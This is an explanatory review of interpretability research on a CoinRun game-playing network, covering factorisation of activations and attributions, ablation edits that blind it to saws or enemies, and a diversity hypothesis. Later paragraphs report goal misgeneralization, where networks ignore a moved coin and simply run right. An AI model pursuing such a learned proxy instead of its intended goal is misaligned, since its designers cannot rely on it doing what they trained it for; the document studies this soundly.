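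Nine of the 16 labels describe scenery, such as "left end of platform" or "top left corner of box". Three refer to the edges of the screen. Only four name something that can kill or reward the player: "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle", "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "agent or enemy moving right" ("agent" means the player's character). Four labels contain an "or", and one of these ends in a question mark.

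Most of these mixtures probably came from the network's channels rather than from NMF. The directions were close to single channels, with one large entry and little else, so a direction that responded to both saws and platforms largely reflected a channel that responded to both.

### Factorising attributions instead

The researchers got more useful factors when they applied NMF to attributions for the value function. They calculated the attributions with integrated gradients, which accounts for how an output changes as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. Suppose an output rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. If the activation is 4, the gradient there is 0, so multiplying the activation by its gradient gives an attribution of 0. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient from 0 to 4 and gives 1. The attributions for the whole layer add up to the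 difference between the value the network gives for the image and the value it would give if every activation in the layer were zero.

Attributions can be negative, so the researchers separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. A position with attributions (3, −2) became two rows, (3, 0) and (0, 2). The same direction can then describe a channel whether it raises or lowers the value. Another option is semi-NMF, which Barez and colleagues describe as the main choice in later work on activations with negative entries. Semi-NMF doesn't allow negative strengths, so it would need two opposite directions for a channel that sometimes raises the value and sometimes lowers it.

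Factorising the attributions into four factors gave directions labelled "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". No platforms or boxes appear among them, and none of the 16 directions from the activations was labelled "enemy moving left".

Factorising activations can give a different result from factorising attributions. Suppose platforms produce an activation of 5 in one channel at 100 positions, and a saw produces an activation of 5 in another channel at four positions. The squared activations add up to 2,500 for the platforms and 100 for the saw, so with k = 1, the single NMF factor describes the platforms. If each platform activation raises the value by 0.001 and each saw activation lowers it by 0.05, the squared attributions add up to 0.0001 for the platforms and 0.01 for the saw, so the factor describes the saw.

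The published comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Hilton and his co-authors compared the four directions from attributions with the first four of the 16 from activations. A fairer test would run NMF with k = 4 on both matrices. The advantage of attributions also depends on which network output they are computed for. Hilton and his co-authors used the value function, which does not choose the actions, so a pattern that affected only the policy could have been missing.

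The attributions helped explain some odd moments in play. Once, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single image, apparently because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin. In another image, it fell from 94% to 85%, apparently because the network mistook the character, coloured grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a saw. Both errors were too brief to affect how the network played. The researchers also traced some failed levels step by step. In one, a moving enemy hid a saw while the character was in mid-air, and the saw reappeared too late for the character to avoid it.

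Other attributions were harder to explain. The saw factor sometimes had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that when objects often appear together, the network can divide their combined effect on the value between them arbitrarily. For example, a coin and a long wall appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both options would give the same value whenever the coin and wall appear together, but the attributions would differ.

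### Blinding the network to saws and enemies

To remove a factor with direction v, the researchers edited the weights of the next convolutional layer. They multiplied the weights that read layer 2b's channels by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖v‖ is the length of v. This has the same effect as removing the part of the activations that points along v before the next layer receives them. If v is (1, 0), activations of (5, 3) become (0, 3). The next layer's output then no longer depends on how strong the factor is.

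The projection can also disturb other factors that use the same channels. If v is (1, 1), a position with activations (0, 2) becomes (−1, 1), even if those activations came entirely from another factor with the direction (0, 1). This was a minor problem in layer 2b because the directions were so close to single channels that the edit amounted to disconnecting one channel out of 32. For the same reason, the experiment tests single channels about as much as it tests NMF, which was mainly used to choose the channels to remove.

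The researchers made one edited network that should be blind to saws and another that should be blind to enemies moving left. They ran each on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit when it failed. They also ran the original network in a version of the game with invisible saws, which shows what complete blindness would do. These are the percentages of levels failed, by cause:

| Network and game | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
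|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit raised the number of levels lost to saws from 37 to 1,276 and left the other causes of failure almost unchanged. General damage to the network would have made it worse at avoiding enemies too. This selective effect is much stronger evidence than a drop in a classifier's score that the network uses a factor, because one could predict from the label "buzzsaw obstacle" which mistakes would follow.

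Making saws invisible added 31.83 percentage points to the failures from saws, while the edit added 12.39, or about 39% as much. The network must therefore also detect saws in other ways. One candidate is the channel behind "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", the other direction from the activations that responded to saws. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit with more directions, but could not get beyond about 50% of the full effect without harming the network's other abilities. These percentages measure collisions rather than information about saws, since a network that detects saws only faintly may still avoid most of them.

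*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* describes the difficulties of both kinds of test. Changing what a network sees tends to change several things at once. For example, moving a pinned queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly can make them unrealistic, as in removal tests on classifiers. The CoinRun results largely avoid both problems, because hiding a saw doesn't change the rest of the picture and the edited networks still played well apart from the predicted collisions.

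The example of the enemies is closer to that of the motorbike wheel. The factors separated enemies by the direction they moved and combined those moving right with the player's character, whereas an annotator would probably give every enemy the same label. The network can tell the directions apart in a still image because enemies leave white trails. After the second edit, failures from enemies moving left rose by 4.53 percentage points and failures from those moving right by only 0.85. The network therefore seems to use a distinction that an ordinary set of labels would omit.

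The difference may have another cause. The character mostly runs right, so enemies moving left come towards it, and a network that was equally blind to all enemies might still hit more of those moving left. Hilton and his co-authors give no results for invisible enemies, which would show how large this effect is. They also give none for removing the direction for enemies moving right, which should reverse the pattern if the network handles the two kinds of enemy separately.

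They say the edits had no statistically measurable effect on other abilities, but a rise from 12 to 97 collisions with enemies moving right is too large to be chance. They point out that enemies can change direction, so the character may have failed to react to an enemy moving left and then hit it after it turned round. The factor may also have helped the network detect all enemies.

### Readable factors depend on the training levels

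The researchers found it much harder to interpret factors in the other four convolutional layers. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised arrangements of colour, and later layers combinations of objects that were hard to decipher. The success in layer 2b therefore doesn't show that NMF can make a whole network readable.

They suspected that layer 2b was readable because it detects objects, and CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level. A network trained on many different arrangements has to recognise the objects themselves. Under what they called the diversity hypothesis, a network will usually develop readable features of a given kind, such as object detectors, if its training examples vary enough in that respect, and usually won't otherwise.

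To test it, they trained networks on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each size. Two researchers then independently rated eight factors from each network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They considered whether a factor consistently picked out the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. Each cell below gives the figures for the two networks:

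| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Factors interpretable, researcher 1 (%) | Factors interpretable, researcher 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62, 64 | 53, 15 | 9, 4 |
| 300 | 67, 68 | 23, 14 | 9, 6 |
| 1,000 | 75, 73 | 11, 15 | 10, 21 |
| 3,000 | 90, 90 | 45, 24 | 26, 45 |
| 10,000 | 98, 97 | 90, 54 | 56, 73 |
| 30,000 | 99, 99 | 75, 90 | 90, 84 |
| 100,000 | 99, 99 | 91, 96 | 70, 78 |

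All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. They differed in how well they handled new levels, and the ratings rose roughly in line with that ability. Averaged over both researchers and both networks, the ratings rose from 20% with 100 training levels to 84% with 100,000.

The individual ratings are much less orderly. The first researcher gave one of the networks trained on 100 levels a rating of 53%, and the second gave it 9%. The researchers acknowledged that the ratings were subjective and that the raters were not completely blind, because a smoothly rising value function hinted that a network had memorised its levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They asked readers to treat the results as mainly illustrative and called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

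The criteria also confuse whether a factor makes sense to a person with whether it describes the network accurately. The raters marked a factor down if it gave importance to background objects, which ought to be irrelevant to the game. But a network that has memorised 100 levels might well use the background to track its progress through a level. The value function of one such network rose smoothly through a level, as if it had memorised the number of steps left, and its factors concentrated on the background. Those factors may have described the network accurately and still received low ratings.

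Even so, the experiment provides a control that most studies of NMF lack. The method and the kinds of object in the game were the same for every network, so neither NMF nor the pictures alone can explain why the factors were far easier to interpret in some networks than in others.

### What the coin factor detected

The label "coin" came from a short list of the patches with the strongest responses, and those patches showed coins. When the researchers looked for the strongest response at each screen position separately, they found a second use that the list had missed. The coin direction from the activations also responded strongly to the square for horizontal speed when it was white, which meant that the character was running right at full speed. The square always appears in the same corner and coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so one direction can detect both without ambiguity.

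The more serious doubt is whether the network looks for the coin. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a network can collect it either by looking for it or by running right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The characters generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. The researchers also ran the network that Hilton and his co-authors had published, and it behaved the same way.

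The character often collects a moved coin anyway, because it runs into the coin on its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a study of the same problem, reports that a standard network got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 points more than a baseline's 55.50%. That difference could come from the standard network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin as their baseline, and found that networks trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one. The coin may therefore have a small effect on play.

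They found no such effect on the value function. They compared its output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher near the end than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels affected the value highlighted the wall at the end at least as much as the coin.

They then let the character pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, although the value was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to "move right", while the value function of the same network had learned "reach the wall". A factor that matters to one output may therefore not matter to the other, which is a reason for caution about factors chosen only by their effect on the value.

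A coin factor had positive attribution in one study while the coin had no measurable effect in the other, perhaps partly because the main experiments used different networks. Langosco and colleagues trained theirs for 200 million steps rather than two billion, on a slightly different version of the game. The shared credit for coins and walls is another possible explanation. A network that adds 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall behaves the same as one that adds 2% for the wall alone, as long as every coin has a wall beside it. Attributions on ordinary levels show how a network divides the credit on those levels, and that division can change when the coin appears without the wall.

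The same researchers repeated the factorisation on levels where they had moved the coin. The coin generally lost its positive attribution, and no single factor now isolated it. Several factors included coins, some together with saws and others with coloured ground. The researchers considered this result somewhat inconclusive, and a commenter suggested several reasons why. They had used the modified levels both to find the directions and to calculate the attributions. The original coin direction might still have affected the value, but too weakly to appear as a separate factor. Keeping the directions from the ordinary game and recalculating only the attributions would test this. One could then check whether the direction had become less active or later layers had stopped responding to it.

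The commenter also warned that a direction's strongest examples may not be typical of it. Suppose a direction has a strength of 10 on a platform alone and 13 on a platform with a saw beside it. If one platform in 50 has a saw, all the strongest examples will contain saws, although 98% of the platforms that activate the direction have none. The commenter thought something similar had happened with "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", since all its examples showed saws but it often responded to platforms without them. A random sample of the positions where a direction is active, including those where it is only weakly active, would reveal this.

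Hilton and his co-authors did not publish an edit that blinded the network to coins. Such an edit might have had little effect on ordinary levels, even if the value function used the coin, because a character that keeps running right will reach the coin whether or not the network detects it. A more informative test would apply the edit to a network that had learned to locate coins, on levels where the coins had been moved.

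A network that pursues the coin is easy to train. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the tendency to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for a network to collect it anywhere. If the diversity hypothesis is right, these networks should also have a coin factor that depends less on the wall. Running NMF on them and then removing that factor would show whether the policy pursues what the factor's label describes.

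In more recent work, researchers try to replace a game-playing network with a model that people can read. Policy distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a network's choices, and Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, base the simpler model on concepts. Such a model could agree with the CoinRun network on every ordinary level while relying on a "coin" concept that the network does not use. Detecting this would require comparing the two models' choices on levels where the coin is not in its usual place.
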